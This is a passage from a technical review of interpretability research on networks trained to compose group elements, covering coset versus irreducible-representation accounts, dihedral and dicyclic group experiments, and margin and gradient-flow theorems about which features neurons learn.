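Researchers also have to write each verifier by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a general recipe based on crosscoders, which are auxiliary networks that describe the activations in many layers of a model with one shared set of features. The recipe could in principle turn any trained crosscoder into a proof about its model, but it gives non-vacuous bounds only for individual layers, because the errors are too large for a whole model. Much of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron. Penalising this during the crosscoder's training raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, but also increased the error in reconstructing the activations by 20%.

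In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) prove bounds on how far an interpretable replacement for one layer of a language model can differ from the original when words in a given sentence are replaced with synonyms. For one layer of GPT-2, retraining the replacement with the verifier in mind reduced this bound by about 90%. These guarantees are narrower than the S5 bounds, which cover every possible input, because they apply only to the neighbourhood of one sentence. The verifier also cannot yet propagate a set of sentences through the full model.

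The Alignment Research Center (ARC) no longer requires a guarantee. ARC's *AlgZoo* uses an explanation to estimate a network's accuracy from its weights, and compares the estimate with what random sampling achieves for the same amount of computation. The estimate may be too high or too low, so computing it doesn't require assuming the worst about every error. Even so, the largest network in this collection that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and substantial work on one with 432 has not succeeded.

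There has been more progress on networks with random weights. Wilson Wu, who led the work on ρ-sets, is a joint first author of *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the paper's methods estimate the average output more efficiently than sampling, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. But a random network has no learned algorithm to explain, so its errors follow predictable statistics that training can disrupt.

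## Groups on which the accounts predict different things

S5 is a poor group for telling the accounts apart. Each of its irreps contains functions that are constant on the cosets of some subgroup, so a neuron can fit both descriptions, and nearly every trained neuron does. On other groups, a neuron can't fit both. For some of these groups the coset account makes no prediction, and for others it rules out weights that the representation account allows.

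### Cyclic groups of prime order

The control with addition modulo 53 showed that a cyclic group of prime order has no cosets that a coset circuit could use. Networks still learn addition modulo 53, 59 and 113 without difficulty, so the coset account, taken literally, cannot hold for every group.

GCR fits cyclic groups of prime order p, since it reduces to the Fourier algorithm on them. The ρ-set account fits them less well. Each nontrivial irrep rotates a plane, and no rotation except the identity fixes a nonzero vector, so the smallest ρ-set is a regular polygon with p corners. A complete circuit for p = 113 would need 113² = 12,769 neurons, one for each pair of corners, while the transformer of Nanda and colleagues had 512. Such a network can contain only a sample of the pairs, and the integral approximation of Yip and colleagues describes it better than an exact double sum.

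### Approximate cosets

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, extended the idea of a coset to cover these groups. They model each neuron with cosines of a single frequency f:

```
left weight     cos( 2πf(x − s)/n )
right weight    cos( 2πf(y − t)/n )
output weight   a positive multiple of cos( 2πf(z − s − t)/n )
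```

The shifts s and t vary from neuron to neuron. When f and n share a factor, the weights are constant on exact cosets. For n = 66, f = 11 and s = 0, the left weight is cos(2πx/6), which depends only on the remainder when x is divided by 6. It is positive when the remainder is 0, 1 or 5, and the numbers with each of these remainders form a coset of 11 elements.

For n = 67 and f = 11, there are no such cosets, and the weight takes 34 different values. Since 6 × 11 is one less than 67, adding 6 to x changes the angle by only one sixty-seventh of a turn. The weight is therefore positive on a run of 33 numbers: 0, ±6, ±12 and so on up to ±96, all taken modulo 67. McCracken and colleagues call such a run an approximate coset. Neighbours in the run have nearly the same weight, but its members are not equivalent.

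They prove that first-layer neurons of this form fire on approximate cosets containing the correct answer. The result is weaker than it sounds because the definition of an approximate coset allows a run of almost any length. For a fixed sum x + y, the pre-activation is a constant times a cosine that depends on x − y, and it is positive for about half of the pairs with that sum. A firing neuron therefore rules out at most one value of the sum, whereas the exact coset neuron built on H₁ and H₅ rules out a fifth of the group. In the approximate case, most of the information is in how strongly the neuron fires, which varies smoothly with the sum.

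### The link to the Chinese remainder theorem

By the Chinese remainder theorem, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder corresponds to a coset, and 10 is the only number in both cosets. Addition modulo 91 therefore splits into two smaller additions, modulo 7 and modulo 13.

A prime modulus has no factors to split by. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks do something similar anyway, using a few frequencies and combining the approximate cosets that each one picks out. They call this template the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. To estimate how many frequencies it needs, they consider a network whose logit for z is the sum of cos(2πf(z − x − y)/n) over m randomly chosen frequencies. With probability at least q, the correct answer leads every other answer by more than δm if

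```
m  >  ( 2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2q) ) / ( ln(π/δ) − 1 )
```

where q and δ lie between 0 and 1. For n = 113 and q = ½, four frequencies are enough for a lead of 0.4, and twelve are enough for a lead of 6. These numbers are close to what networks learn, since the transformers trained on C113 used three to five frequencies and the plain networks of Chughtai and colleagues used 10 to 15.

The resemblance to the Chinese remainder theorem is limited. A remainder modulo 7 leaves 13 candidates below 91, and the remainder modulo 13 eliminates all but one. With a prime modulus, however, a single frequency already gives the correct answer the highest score, and more frequencies only widen its lead. The sum of cosines in the theorem is also, up to a factor of two, the sum of characters that GCR computes, so the theorem supports GCR's scoring rule as much as it supports approximate cosets.

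McCracken and colleagues experimented on perceptrons and transformers with one to four layers. In the perceptrons, they could replace every neuron with a sum of fitted sine waves and keep 100% accuracy. The later layers of transformers also needed waves in x + y. The number of frequencies grew roughly as the logarithm of the modulus, for both prime and composite moduli. But networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learned nearly every available frequency. McCracken and colleagues do not know why adding an embedding or a second layer changes this.

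Addition modulo 66 is a more revealing test because the network can use exact cosets. A network that applied the Chinese remainder theorem exactly would use the cosets modulo 2, 3 and 11. The trained networks learned frequencies that share a factor with 66 disproportionately often, but many learned only one such frequency, along with others that share no factor with 66. McCracken and colleagues found no meaningful difference between neurons with the two kinds of frequency.

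The ρ-set account can explain the preference. The polygon for frequency 11 is a hexagon, so a complete circuit needs 36 neurons, compared with 66² = 4,356 for a frequency that shares no factor with 66. McCracken and colleagues also noticed that a frequency dividing the modulus sometimes has fewer neurons, as we would expect from this count.

Approximate cosets change the coset account more than they defend it. In the original account, each neuron is constant on the cosets of a subgroup, which does not follow from irreps. With a prime modulus, step sizes and frequencies correspond one to one, apart from sign, so a neuron that responds to runs with step 6 modulo 67 is just a neuron that uses frequency 11. The new claim is still restrictive, because fewer than 150,000 of the 2⁶⁷ subsets of the integers modulo 67 are runs with a constant step, but GCR's features imply it too.

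McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group use exact or approximate coset circuits. Testing this requires defining approximate cosets for any group. They suggest measuring distance on a Cayley graph, which connects each element to those reached by multiplying it by chosen elements.

### What the geometry of addition adds

Later work on addition is more relevant to GCR's multiplication step than to cosets. Zhong and others had reported that transformers learn one of two circuits. In the Clock circuit, the Fourier algorithm of Nanda and colleagues, attention does the multiplication and gives a point on a circle, whereas in the Pizza circuit attention only adds the two input vectors. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared 703 networks of each of four designs, all with one hidden layer and trained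 on addition modulo 59.

They grouped neurons by frequency and treated each input pair's pre-activations as a point in space. They proved that the points lie on a flat disc if every neuron has the same shift for both inputs, and on a torus, the surface of a ring, if the two shifts are independent. The points formed a disc in both kinds of transformer and in the networks that added the two embeddings, and a torus in the networks that kept the embeddings separate. The circle required by the Clock circuit did not appear at this stage, even in the transformers that were supposed to have it.

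A disc or a torus arises when each pre-activation is a function of x plus a function of y. So the ReLU did the multiplication in these networks, even where attention could have done it. This makes the transformers more like the plain S5 networks, in which only the ReLU can multiply. The S5 networks also keep their inputs separate, and their vectors b and b′ vary independently, much as the two shifts do on the torus.

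### Groups with plenty of exact cosets

The elementary p-groups are at the opposite extreme. Their elements are lists of two or more numbers, added entry by entry modulo a prime p. Each nontrivial irrep turns a list into an angle by taking a weighted sum of its entries. The lists that share a weighted sum, and so an angle, form a coset, so every irrep-sparse function on these groups is also coset-concentrated. In *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure*, McCracken, Ayestas Hilgert and colleagues (2026) found neurons that respond only to coset structures, as both accounts predict.

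Dihedral groups are a less extreme case. A reflection of a polygon fixes the vectors along its mirror line, so each two-dimensional irrep contains functions that are constant on the cosets of a two-element subgroup. *Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication* (2026) reports that neurons in perceptrons and transformers respond to exact or approximate cosets, and that the number of separate structures they form grows only logarithmically. The paper presents this as a step towards proving that networks use cosets to divide all group multiplication into subproblems. Dicyclic groups, which closely resemble dihedral ones, are a harder case for that conjecture.

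### Why dicyclic groups separate cosets from irreps

In a dihedral group, a rotation r and a reflection s satisfy srs⁻¹ = r⁻¹. A dicyclic group has the same rule, but r has even order 2n and s² is rⁿ instead of the identity. Every element that is not a power of r then squares to rⁿ and has order four, so z = rⁿ is the only element of order two. The eight quaternions ±1, ±i, ±j and ±k are a small example, with z = −1.

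Let ρ be an irrep in which z acts as −I, and let H be a subgroup with an even number of elements. By Cauchy's theorem, H contains an element of order two, which can only be z. If every element of H fixes a vector v, then

```
v  =  ρ(z)v  =  −v,   so v = 0
```

Subgroups of odd order contain only powers of r, because all other elements have order four. In a faithful two-dimensional irrep, a power of r other than the identity does not have 1 as an eigenvalue, so it also fixes no nonzero vector. Therefore, no subgroup with more than one element fixes a nonzero vector in such an irrep.

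The lemma that Stander and colleagues used to explain irrep sparsity implies that a function constant on the cosets of a nontrivial subgroup has no component in a faithful irrep of a dicyclic group. A nonzero function that is irrep-sparse in such an irrep therefore cannot be coset-concentrated.

The coset account therefore implies that no neuron uses the faithful irreps, even in combination with other irreps. Under GCR, a network can use them, and a single faithful irrep is enough to solve the task.

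The dicyclic group of order 104 has 25 two-dimensional irreps, 12 of them faithful. A coset circuit can avoid the faithful ones by using subgroups that contain z to identify the product up to a factor of z, and the 13-element subgroup to decide between the two remaining candidates. The ρ-set account allows faithful irreps, but a complete circuit for one needs 10,816 neurons because the smallest ρ-set has 104 vectors. A trained network's weights would show which kind of solution it had learned.

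### Complex and quaternionic irreps

The faithful irreps of dicyclic groups also differ in type from those of S5. Algebraists call a complex irrep real if it has a version with real matrix entries. It is of complex type if some values of its character are not real. If the character is real but no version with real entries exists, the irrep is quaternionic. The Frobenius–Schur indicator, the average of χ(g²) over the group, is 1, 0 or −1 for the three types. (The appendix of Wu and colleagues leaves out the square, which would give 0 for every nontrivial irrep.)

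For a faithful irrep of a dihedral group, the rotations' terms in this average sum to zero. The reflections, which make up the other half of the group, square to the identity, where χ = 2, so the indicator is 1. In a dicyclic group, the corresponding half of the elements square to z, where χ = −2, so the indicator is −1.

In a preliminary study of complex and quaternionic irreps, Wu and colleagues rewrote each irrep with real matrices of twice the size. They then fitted coefficient matrices to each neuron's weights, as they had for S5. These matrices had rank close to one for real irreps, two for complex irreps and four for quaternionic irreps. Wu and colleagues speculate that, for complex irreps, the networks run the same ρ-set algorithm with complex numbers and take the real part.

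The ranks are more informative for larger irreps. The entries of the enlarged matrices are not independent functions, so many coefficient matrices fit the same weights. If the fit selects the one with the smallest norm, as many least-squares routines do, its rank must be two for every frequency of a cyclic group and four for every two-dimensional quaternionic irrep, whatever the network has learned. A three-dimensional complex irrep, by contrast, could give rank two, four or six.

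Irreps of complex type can still contain exact coset functions. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* includes networks trained on a group of 21 elements whose two three-dimensional irreps are of complex type. A three-element subgroup fixes a nonzero vector in each of these irreps, so both contain exact coset functions. Dicyclic groups are a better test because their faithful irreps contain no such functions.

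### Two groups with the same character table

Brook Stefanou (June 2026) trained networks on the dihedral and dicyclic groups of order 104. The two groups have the same character table, so a test that uses only characters cannot distinguish them. But the dihedral group has 53 elements of order two, while the dicyclic group has one. All 25 of the dihedral group's two-dimensional irreps are real, whereas the dicyclic group has 12 real and 13 quaternionic ones.

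The main experiments used a one-layer transformer trained on 40% of the multiplication table. Stefanou repeated them with 31 plain networks per group, each with one hidden ReLU layer.

| Measurement | Dihedral | Dicyclic |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers that generalised | 129 of 138 | 112 of 138 |
| Median epoch of generalisation | 18,500 | 37,700 |
| Mean matrix-versus-trace gap, transformers | 0.063 | 0.038 |
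| Median matrix-versus-trace gap, transformers | 0.043 | 0.014 |
| Epochs to generalise, plain networks | about 5,700 | about 15,800 |
| Mean matrix-versus-trace gap, plain networks | 0.021 | 0.012 |

The groups differ most clearly in how hard they are to learn. Of the 26 transformers that failed on the dicyclic group, 17 only memorised their training pairs, while all nine that failed on the dihedral group reached a test accuracy of at least 88%. All the plain networks eventually learned the dicyclic group, but they took nearly three times as long as on the dihedral group.

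Stefanou also tracked when each irrep's share of the embedding grew. In 94 of the 105 dicyclic runs examined, the quaternionic irreps developed at the same time as the real ones or later. They typically developed about 10,500 epochs later, close to the point of generalisation.

*Grokking as a Subspace Search* proves a limit on accuracy that explains this timing. If all the irreps in a network's embeddings send the same subgroup K to the identity matrix, elements that differ by a member of K get the same embedding, so accuracy on the whole multiplication table cannot exceed 1/|K|. In the dicyclic group, all the one-dimensional and real two-dimensional irreps send z to the identity. Without a quaternionic irrep, a network can therefore answer at most half of the pairs correctly.

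Networks trained on the dihedral group also need an irrep that distinguishes the half-turn from the identity, but there the irrep is real. The late growth of the quaternionic irreps may therefore reflect their role in making this distinction rather than their type. Checking whether the corresponding dihedral irreps also grow late would help separate the two explanations.

Network size may also matter. In preliminary runs with transformers four times as wide, the networks took about as long on the dicyclic group as on the dihedral one. This is weak evidence, with only four runs per group, but under the ρ-set account size could matter because a complete circuit for a faithful irrep needs 52² = 2,704 neurons on the dihedral group and four times as many on the dicyclic group.

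### What the coset probes tested

Stefanou looked for cosets with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal state to predict which coset of a normal subgroup contained the product. Many probes reached 100% accuracy, but a reference classifier that used only the irreps prominent in the network's embedding did as well or better on average. Stefanou concluded that cosets add nothing beyond the irreps the network uses. In the plain networks, the probes' average advantage over the reference classifier was also statistically indistinguishable from zero, though slightly positive for the dihedral group.

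An excess of zero is weaker evidence against coset circuits than it appears, because a network with irrep-sparse coset detectors should also produce it. In S5, the neurons that detect cosets of H₁ lie entirely in the standard irrep, so a reference built from that irrep would also match the probe.

The probes also covered only the seven nontrivial proper normal subgroups, which left out the subgroups that matter most to the comparison. S5's only nontrivial proper normal subgroup is A5, and the coset circuits for S5 rely mostly on subgroups that are not normal. In the order-104 groups, functions that are constant on the cosets of the probed subgroups never involve a faithful irrep. Each of the dihedral group's 52 reflections generates a subgroup whose cosets appear in the group's faithful irreps, but none of these subgroups is normal.

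A better test would be to delete the faithful irreps from the embedding of a network trained on the dicyclic group. Stefanou calculated that coset membership for the seven subgroups accounts for 56 of the 104 dimensions of functions on the group, and the twelve faithful irreps account for the other 48, with four each. Stefanou could not remove the faithful part from the network's internal state, because the directions used to separate cosets filled all 64 available dimensions. But Stefanou had already removed single irreps from the embedding of a network trained on C113, where deleting any of three important ones raised the loss by 9 to 17. If deleting the faithful irreps caused similar damage, the dicyclic network would depend on structure that exact cosets cannot supply.

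### A difference in the unexpected direction

The matrix-versus-trace gap measures how much more of the logits' variance the full matrices ρ(abc⁻¹) explain than their traces do. The gap was exactly zero on C113, as expected for a group whose complex irreps are one-dimensional. Stefanou expected a smaller gap for the dihedral group, reasoning that real matrices contain fewer independent numbers than complex ones. But the dihedral gap was larger in 70 of the 105 matched pairs of runs, and Stefanou had no explanation for this.

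The formula for the ρ-set circuit suggests that quaternionic irreps should add nothing to the gap, because their terms in the logits are proportional to the character. The logits are sums of terms Tᵀρ(w)T, where T is a sum of vectors from the ρ-set. In a quaternionic irrep, if w is a power of r, ρ(w) rotates every vector through the same angle θ, and the term is the squared length of T times cos θ. For any other w, ρ(w)² = −I. Since ρ(w) also preserves lengths, its transpose is −ρ(w), and the term is zero for every T. The character is likewise proportional to cos θ in the first case and zero in the second.

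In the dihedral group, a reflection has trace zero, but Tᵀρ(w)T is generally not zero. The ρ-set account therefore predicts a larger gap for the dihedral group, as observed. This explanation is tentative because the transformers had only 256 neurons, too few to contain complete circuits for the faithful irreps. The gap in the dicyclic networks could come from their real irreps or from departures from the formula.

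The result is also somewhat sensitive to which runs are included. *Irreducible representations versus cosets*, Stefanou's first write-up of the project, had 27 matched pairs of runs, with average gaps of 0.074 and 0.055, and described the lack of a significant difference (p = 0.25) as a real null result. With 105 pairs the difference became significant (p = 0.0019), but it would not be significant without the ten dihedral runs with the largest gaps.

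This was Stefanou's first interpretability project, and it covers one pair of groups. The probes and the gap are correlational, since they measure what information is present, not how the network uses it. The results show that character tables leave out something that affects learning, but they do not distinguish between matrix multiplication and coset detection.

### Modular multiplication and structures that are not groups

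The nonzero numbers modulo 113 form a cyclic group of 112 elements under multiplication. Because 112 has many factors, this group has exact cosets that addition modulo 113 lacks. The four main frequencies in the transformer that Nguyen studied were 2, 8, 47 and 56. All but 47 share a factor with 112 and correspond to exact cosets. Frequency 56, for example, separates the squares modulo 113 from the non-squares.

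These three frequencies cannot distinguish a number from its negative, so a network with only those three could be correct on at most half of the pairs. Frequency 47 makes that distinction. The network mixes exact and approximate cosets, as the networks trained on addition modulo 66 did. In follow-up experiments with ten primes from 59 to 113, Nguyen found between four and seven main frequencies.

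Chen and colleagues extend GCR to numbers that have no inverse by sorting the numbers modulo 165 into eight classes according to their greatest common divisor with 165. Each class is a group under multiplication with its own identity, even though the full set of numbers is not a group. Similarly, the numbers 3, 6, 9 and 12 form a group modulo 15 with identity 6. In this group, the inverse of 12 is 3, because 12 × 3 = 36, which is 6 modulo 15.

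Their version of GCR first identifies the class that contains the product, then scores each candidate in that class using its inverse within the class. In each of the five larger classes modulo 165, a subset of the available frequencies explains more than 94% of the embedding's variance. All of these classes are commutative, so their complex irreps are one-dimensional and GCR's matrix product reduces to adding angles. The experiments extend GCR's features and scoring rule to a new setting, but they do not show how a network would multiply larger matrices.

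## What the theory of training says about which features appear

The three accounts came from inspecting trained networks. Two mathematical results instead start from the training objective and derive what the neurons must look like. Both support the claim that each neuron uses a single irrep, but both replace the ReLU with squaring, which removes the reason to expect cosets.

### The largest margin for a given size of weights

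A network's margin on the whole multiplication table is its smallest margin on any pair of inputs. Scaling up the weights increases the margin without changing any answer, so networks can be compared fairly only at the same total weight size. The maximum-margin solution is the network with the largest margin at that size. Wei and others proved in 2019 that if a network minimises the usual loss plus a penalty on the size of its weights, its margin, once the weights are rescaled to a fixed size, approaches the maximum as the penalty shrinks to zero.

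Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, worked out these solutions for group composition. Their network has one hidden layer and no biases, and each neuron squares its pre-activation:

```
f(z | x, y)  =  Σ_i  u_i(z) · ( l_i(x) + r_i(y) )²
```

The measure of weight size is the sum of the cubed lengths of each neuron's full list of weights. It scales the same way as the network's output, because doubling every weight multiplies both by eight.

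The margin is hard to analyse directly, because the highest wrong logit depends on all the neurons at once. The proof replaces it with a weighted average of the wrong logits, which makes the average margin a sum of separate contributions from each neuron. Expanding the square gives l², r² and 2lr, and only the last term affects the average margin. This term splits further by irrep. If A, B and C are the coefficient matrices of l, r and u for a d-dimensional irrep, its contribution is a multiple of

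```
tr(CᵀBA) / d²
```

This expression multiplies three sets of weights together, so an irrep with a share s of the neuron's squared length can contribute only in proportion to s^(3/2). A neuron therefore always does better by specialising in one irrep than by dividing its weights among several. For example, a neuron that divides its weights evenly between two equally good irreps gets 2 × (1/2)^(3/2), or about 71%, of what it would get from one alone.

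By the same argument, tr(CᵀBA) is largest for given sizes when A = abᵀ, B = caᵀ and C = cbᵀ up to scale. All three matrices therefore have rank one, and the left and right weights share the vector a. This result appears in the proof but not in the theorem statement.

A network can get every answer right without any of this structure. Morwani and colleagues describe one that memorises the table with two neurons for each pair of inputs, which would take 28,800 neurons for S5. Its weights are spread across all the irreps, and its margin is smaller.

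### What the margin theorem assumes

The theorem applies to groups whose irreps are all real, and it requires the number of neurons to be at least twice the sum of d³ over the nontrivial irreps. For S5 this minimum is 1,190, but the networks in the three main papers had 128 neurons. The theorem also requires the sum of the nontrivial characters, each multiplied by d^(3/2), to be negative at every element except the identity. S5 satisfies this condition, but only narrowly for five-cycles, where the sum is about −0.3.

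Under these conditions, the network must use every nontrivial irrep and give all wrong answers the same score. One optimal network sums the characters of these irreps, each weighted by the irrep's dimension. On S5, this gives the correct answer a score of 119 and every other answer −1, up to scale. For groups that don't meet the character condition, a more general version of the argument can still yield neurons that each use a single irrep, but the network may use only some of the irreps.

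Morwani and colleagues trained squaring networks on S3, S4 and S5, with 30, 200 and 2,000 neurons respectively. The margins approached the predicted maxima, and each neuron settled on a single irrep. The single-irrep prediction also held approximately for a ReLU network trained on addition modulo 71 with the usual penalty on squared weights. In that network, the strongest frequency typically made up about 90% of a neuron's embedding, compared with almost exactly 100% in a squaring network.

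The prediction that every irrep appears does not hold for the ReLU networks trained on S5, which typically use two of the six nontrivial irreps. Those networks are much narrower than the theorem requires, and their weight decay is strong, while the theorem assumes it is vanishingly small. The theorem also describes the best possible network, which gradient descent may not find.

### Following a neuron through training

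*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* studies the path that training takes under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the complete table of any finite group. The neurons again square their pre-activations. Each neuron's left, right and output weights start at independent random points on a sphere, and training keeps their lengths fixed. A small constant multiplies the network's output, so all the logits stay close to zero.

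With such small logits, the loss on a pair is roughly a constant plus the average logit minus the correct one. This is linear in the logits, so it splits into a separate term for each neuron, and each neuron trains as if the others did not exist. For real irreps, the function that each neuron climbs is

```
Ω  =  Σ  tr(CᵀBA) / d²,   summed over the nontrivial irreps
```

This energy, Ω, is the expression from the margin argument with every irrep weighted equally. If l, r and u each average zero over the group, Ω is also the average of l(x)·r(y)·u(xy) over all input pairs (x, y). It is large when the product of the two input weights tends to match the output weight of the correct answer.

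The theorem states that, with probability 1, each neuron ends with a single irrep or conjugate pair, its coefficient matrices have rank one, and C is a positive multiple of BA. The proof classifies every point where the flow can stop. Points with several irreps or a higher rank are saddles, where some direction still increases the objective, and a random start ends at one with probability zero. The paper says it is the first to identify this rank-one alignment, but Wu and colleagues had already reported it in ReLU networks.

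The rank-one claim cannot hold for every finite group. In a two-dimensional quaternionic irrep, such as a faithful irrep of a dicyclic group, each matrix ρ(g) represents a quaternion of length 1. The coefficient matrix of a real-valued function is a sum of these matrices with real weights, so it also represents a quaternion. Every nonzero quaternion is invertible, so a nonzero coefficient matrix has rank two. S5 is unaffected because all its irreps are real.

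The theorem also concerns the simplified loss. A separate bound shows that the true path stays close to the simplified one for any fixed length of time, provided the output constant is small enough. In a second stage of training, the weights stay frozen and only the output constant grows. This drives the loss to zero if the neurons together already give the correct answer the highest score.

The paper proves this last condition for commutative groups whose nontrivial irreps are all of complex type, using one embedding for both inputs. In the limit of many neurons, the logit for z is then proportional to

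```
2·[z = xy]  +  [z = x²]  +  [z = y²]  +  constant
```

where each bracket is again 1 if true and 0 if false. For 2 + 4 modulo 15, the correct answer 6 scores 2, while 4 and 8 each score 1 because they are the doubles of the inputs.

The evidence that the condition holds for noncommutative groups is experimental. The network trained on the 21-element group mentioned earlier reached 100% accuracy. Each of its 20 strongest neurons settled on one conjugate pair, and the ratio of the second singular value to the first shrank towards zero in the coefficient matrices.

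### Why squaring gives no cosets

The rank-one form gives l(x) = bᵀρ(x)a, the same form as the left weight in the ρ-set account. To be constant on cosets, the neuron also needs a vector that some non-identity element fixes, and the energy does not favour such vectors.

Rotating a, b and c independently within an irrep does not change Ω, the lengths of the weights or the random starting distribution. For a real irrep, the final vectors must therefore point in uniformly random directions. In a faithful irrep of dimension above 1, the vectors fixed by any non-identity element lie in a finite number of smaller subspaces, and a random vector has probability zero of being in one. A neuron that followed this flow to the standard irrep of S5 would therefore have 120 different left weights, one for each group element, whereas a ReLU neuron typically has five.

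The margin theorem gives no reason to expect cosets either. Its optimal network can use matrix entries in any orthonormal basis, and most bases contain no vector with a nontrivial stabiliser. Neither paper measured coset concentration in its squaring networks, although this would be easy to check with the measure that Stander and colleagues defined.

| | Maximum margin, squaring | Gradient flow, squaring | Trained ReLU networks on S5 |
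|---|---|---|---|
| Irreps in each neuron | one | one | one |
| Rank of A, B and C | one | one | close to one |
| Vector a within an irrep of dimension above 1 | must vary between neurons | random for each neuron | shared, in networks that fit the ρ-set account |
| Vectors b and c | any orthonormal basis will do | random for each neuron | from a small ρ-set |

The vector a differs for a reason that bears on GCR. Neurons that share one a can use only d of the d² independent matrix entries of ρ(x), which is too few for the tie among wrong answers that the margin theorem requires. When a runs through an orthonormal basis, the cross terms from squaring add up to

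```
Σ_a  ( bᵀρ(x)a ) · ( aᵀρ(y)c )   =   bᵀρ(x)ρ(y)c   =   bᵀρ(xy)c
```

This is matrix multiplication, the step of GCR that no one could find in the ReLU networks. The random vectors of the gradient flow have the same effect on average. If all the irreps are real, averaging over a, b and c gives logits that are sums of characters, as in GCR. GCR therefore describes wide squaring networks well.

The difference between the activations also suggests why ReLU networks might tend to learn ρ-sets. In a squaring network, the vectors b affect the cross terms only through the sum of bbᵀ, which is the same for every orthonormal basis. A ReLU network's output depends on more than this sum. Summing over a set that the group permutes is a simple way to give every pair of inputs the same margin, and a small set needs few neurons. This explanation is plausible, but neither theorem shows that training finds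 such sets.

Wu and colleagues give a similar heuristic explanation for why a is shared. Sharing a makes the network bi-equivariant, which produces the equal margins that a maximum-margin solution must have. But squaring networks have equal margins even when a varies, so the need for equal margins cannot fully explain why a is shared.

### Which irreps a run selects

The highest energy a neuron can reach with a real irrep of dimension d is proportional to 1/√d. In S5, a sign neuron can therefore reach twice the energy of a standard neuron. If every neuron reached the highest possible energy, a network trained on S5 would contain only sign neurons and could learn only parity. The margin theorem avoids this by weighting the wrong answers so that all the irreps are equally good.

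Under gradient flow, a neuron climbs to whichever peak lies uphill from its starting point, which need not be the highest. Random weights have more of their squared length in larger irreps, which gives those irreps an initial advantage. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* reports that neurons trained on S4 learned larger irreps more often, despite their lower energy. The squaring network that Morwani and colleagues trained on S5 also had more neurons for the larger irreps.

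ReLU networks trained on S5 show nearly the opposite preference, learning the sign and standard irreps most often. The number of neurons that a complete ρ-set circuit needs predicts this preference better, but no one has derived that rule from training.

The theory is most complete for the commutative groups described above, where every nontrivial irrep is equally likely to dominate a given neuron. If the phases are already aligned and the input and output weights start with equal magnitudes at each irrep, the irrep with the largest starting magnitude becomes dominant. These results apply to individual neurons and don't determine which irreps remain in a narrow network whose neurons must solve the task together.

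In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, Levine (2026) poses the question of which features appear as an open problem. A network with one hidden layer of fixed width is trained on a given finite group by gradient flow with weight decay, starting from Gaussian random weights. The irreps visible in its final outputs form a random subset of the group's irreps. The problem is to find the probability of each subset as a function of the width and the strength of the decay. Levine suggests trying to explain the frequencies that Chughtai and colleagues recorded.

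The two theorems cover only limiting cases. The margin theorem applies to wide networks with vanishing weight decay, where every nontrivial irrep appears if the group meets the theorem's conditions. The gradient-flow theorem leaves out weight decay and makes the loss linear, which removes any competition between neurons. Both also assume training on the complete multiplication table, so they cannot explain why a network trained on part of the table generalises only after a delay, or why that delay is longer for dicyclic groups than for dihedral ones.
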